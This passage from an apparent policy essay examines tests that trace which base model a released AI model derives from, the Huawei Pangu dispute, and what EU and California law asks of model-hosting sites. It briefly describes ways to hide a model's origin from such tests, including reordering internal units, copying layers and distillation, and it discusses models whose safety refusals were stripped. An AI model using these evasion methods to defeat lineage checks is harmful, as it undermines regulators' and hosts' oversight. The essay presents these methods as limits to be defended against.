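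It is harder to tell whether one model descends directly from another than whether the two are related at all. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tested whether a method could reject false claims of direct descent. The method scored 0.977 for models in the Llama 3 family and 0.990 for versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. The score is the chance that the method ranks a true pair above a false one, so for Llama 3 it would get the order wrong about once in 43 comparisons. That may be accurate enough to justify opening an inquiry but not imposing a fine.

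### What the tests miss

An uploader can try to hide a model's origin in several ways. Consistently reordering a model's internal units leaves its answers unchanged but scrambles the position-by-position comparison. One of modelDNA's four methods is designed to withstand this, though Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that people thought were robust. Copying layers can also hide a model's origin. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its makers built by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. They disclosed this, but someone else could do the same in secret.

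Distillation leaves no trace of the teacher in the student's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven lineage tests, counts distilled students as unrelated models, so a test gets credit for not linking a student to its teacher. That is right for finding out who copied the weights, but a law that treats distilled models as derivatives, as New York's first text did, would need other evidence, such as records of purchases from the teacher's developer or similarities in how the two models answer. The largest network in the experiments had about 30 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to models hundreds of times that size.

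Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions, so an analyst with a list of likely parents can estimate those proportions. For a merge called Monarch-7B, Bin Adil and Aamir estimated proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 its maker had published. This would help an official find out which licences applied. If the true parent is missing from the list, however, the method divides its contribution among more distant ancestors.

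Lineage tests can identify the base model, which a regulator needs to know to apply the one-third rule, but they can't measure how much compute a modifier used. For that, the regulator would need invoices and training logs. The tests also require access to the weights, which Europe's AI Office could demand from a company that keeps its model private. A fingerprint takes up only about 1.5 megabytes, so the company could hand that over instead of the model, provided an official watched the company make it.

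### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

These methods are far from settling a case, as the best-known accusation based on them shows. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which argued that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two models' attention curves had a correlation of 0.927. The group also found that the models were closely similar in another part of the network, where Qwen2.5-14B differed substantially from a second model in Alibaba's own family.

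Huawei denied the claim. The group's online repository disappeared, and the argument continued in the international press. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people disputed the figure of 0.927 for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, and that no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

The evidence is suggestive, since 0.927 is well above the usual range for unrelated models. But it comes from an accuser nobody could question, and the comparison is harder to interpret because the two models have different designs. A regulator would want an independent laboratory to run several tests, and would then ask Huawei for its training records.

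Under European law, whether Huawei built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B would matter less than the publicity suggests, because Huawei would count as a provider either way. Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. The model uses about 16 billion parameters for each token, so this took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-14B on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If Huawei had started from Qwen, it would have added nearly 80 per cent of the original compute, well above the one-third threshold at which a company that modifies a model counts as a provider.

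The paperwork would change, because Huawei would have to describe all its training data as an original developer but only the data it had added as a modifier. Admitting to the derivation would therefore have reduced its duties, although it would also have had to credit Alibaba under Qwen's licence. This is hypothetical, because Huawei's licence for its open Pangu models bars their use in the EU.

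### What disappears between generations

Information about a model's origin is lost through neglect much more often than through concealment. When Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, they found that model cards became shorter from one generation to the next and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. The licences of derived models also often omitted restrictions in the parent's licence.

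The chain from an original model to a later version usually runs through other people's derivatives. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) mapped 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family and found that the fine-tuned chat version, not the raw model, had the most connections. If Alibaba attached a warning only to the raw model, it could be two or three steps away from most of the people who needed it.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, found almost 35,000 downloadable image-generation models made to imitate identifiable people, mainly on the sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 per cent of the models depicted women. Many were adapters, which someone with a good home computer can make in 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs.

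The licence for the early Stable Diffusion models forbids using them to harass people, and anyone who shares a derivative must pass that restriction on. The hosting sites' terms also prohibited models for harassing people. Neither the licence nor the terms had much effect, because the developer of the base model did not see the uploads, and the sites saw them but had not acted on most.

### What the law asks of hosts

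A hosting site is better placed than anyone else to notice a derivative, because it stores the file, has an account for the uploader and can see how many people download it. Some duties would naturally fall to large hosts under Slater's principle that duties should follow knowledge and control.

European law places few duties on hosting sites. Under the AI Act, a site is the provider only of its own models, not of those its users upload. The Act also sets duties for distributors, but these concern high-risk systems. A host's main obligations come from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. A site must let people report illegal material, and it can become liable if it knows about such material and does not remove it promptly. Governments cannot require it to monitor everything its users upload.

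This works fairly well for a model whose purpose is plainly illegal, but badly for a chat model that no longer refuses harmful requests, because the model itself is usually legal and the site has nothing illegal to remove.

California will go further from 1 January 2027. Under its AI Transparency Act, which Assembly Bill 853 amended in 2025, sites that offer model weights or source code for download must not knowingly make available a generative AI system that does not put the required disclosures into its output. The disclosures include hidden markers that identify images, video and audio as AI-generated.

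The duty covers only labelling, not dangerous abilities or a model's origin, but it could still affect small releasers considerably. The Act's direct duties apply to systems with more than a million monthly users, while the hosting clause does not appear to have a size threshold. A hobbyist whose fine-tuned image generator drops the hidden marker might have no direct duty under the Act, yet the hosting site might still remove the model.

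What the law requires of hosts depends heavily on the word "knowingly". In many image generators, ordinary software adds the marker after the model has made the picture, so a host cannot tell from the weights alone whether the finished system will label its output. A host that never tests anything may never find out unless a user complains, so the law may end up working as a complaints procedure.

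### What else a host could do

Requiring uploaders to name the base model would be the easiest step. A host could check the answer with a lineage test. At modelDNA's speed, one computer would need less than seven hours to test the roughly 200 Qwen derivatives that appear each day, and 100 computers would need about 40 days to test all 2.9 million models that Hugging Face held in July 2026. If the test result differed from the uploader's answer, the host could ask for an explanation before displaying anything, which would limit the damage from false matches.

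A host could also run the short refusal test that none of the three scholarly proposals provides. Answering 200 harmful requests at 500 tokens each would take an 8-billion-parameter model about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. Even at a twentieth of the chip speed in the Commission's example, the test would take about a minute, less time than loading the model, and cost around four cents. Someone who had accidentally damaged a model's safeguards while modifying it would find out without needing any expertise.

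The result should probably be a label and a message to the uploader, not an automatic ban. Researchers need models without refusals to study them, and a model for emergency doctors or novelists may answer questions that a crude test flags as harmful. A host that faced fines for every mistake would remove too much. Smaller sites could not afford staff to handle appeals, so heavy duties might also leave Hugging Face with fewer competitors.

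Hosts could help most by passing on warnings. A developer that discovers a serious flaw in a base model cannot contact the people who built on it, but the host can, as long as its records of which models derive from which are accurate. Messaging the makers of a few thousand derivatives would take very little effort.

### Whether uploaders would go elsewhere

One objection to site rules is that users who dislike them will move to another site, and some already have. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

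They could also have avoided hosts by using peer-to-peer sharing, which sends a file directly between users' computers and leaves no central copy to remove. Meta's first Llama model leaked this way in 2023, and the French company Mistral has published models using the same method. A rule for American and European hosts would not bind ModelScope, Alibaba's sharing site, unless it served those markets.

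How much this weakens the case for host duties depends on whom the duties are meant to affect. Someone who strips a model in order to misuse it can do so at home and never upload anything. But the Civitai ban seems to have had some effect on public uploads. The 5,000 re-uploaded models are about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues counted, although the two counts used different methods and other copies may have gone to places where nobody counted them. Even if copies remain online, a file that is hard to find will generally reach fewer people than one on a popular, searchable site.

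Most uploaders publish on a large site because other people will find their work there, and they have no reason to leave if the site asks for the parent model's name and a one-minute test. Light duties like these would therefore keep the careless majority where the host or the original developer can warn them about problems. An outright ban on models without refusals would mainly move those models to places where neither could send a warning.
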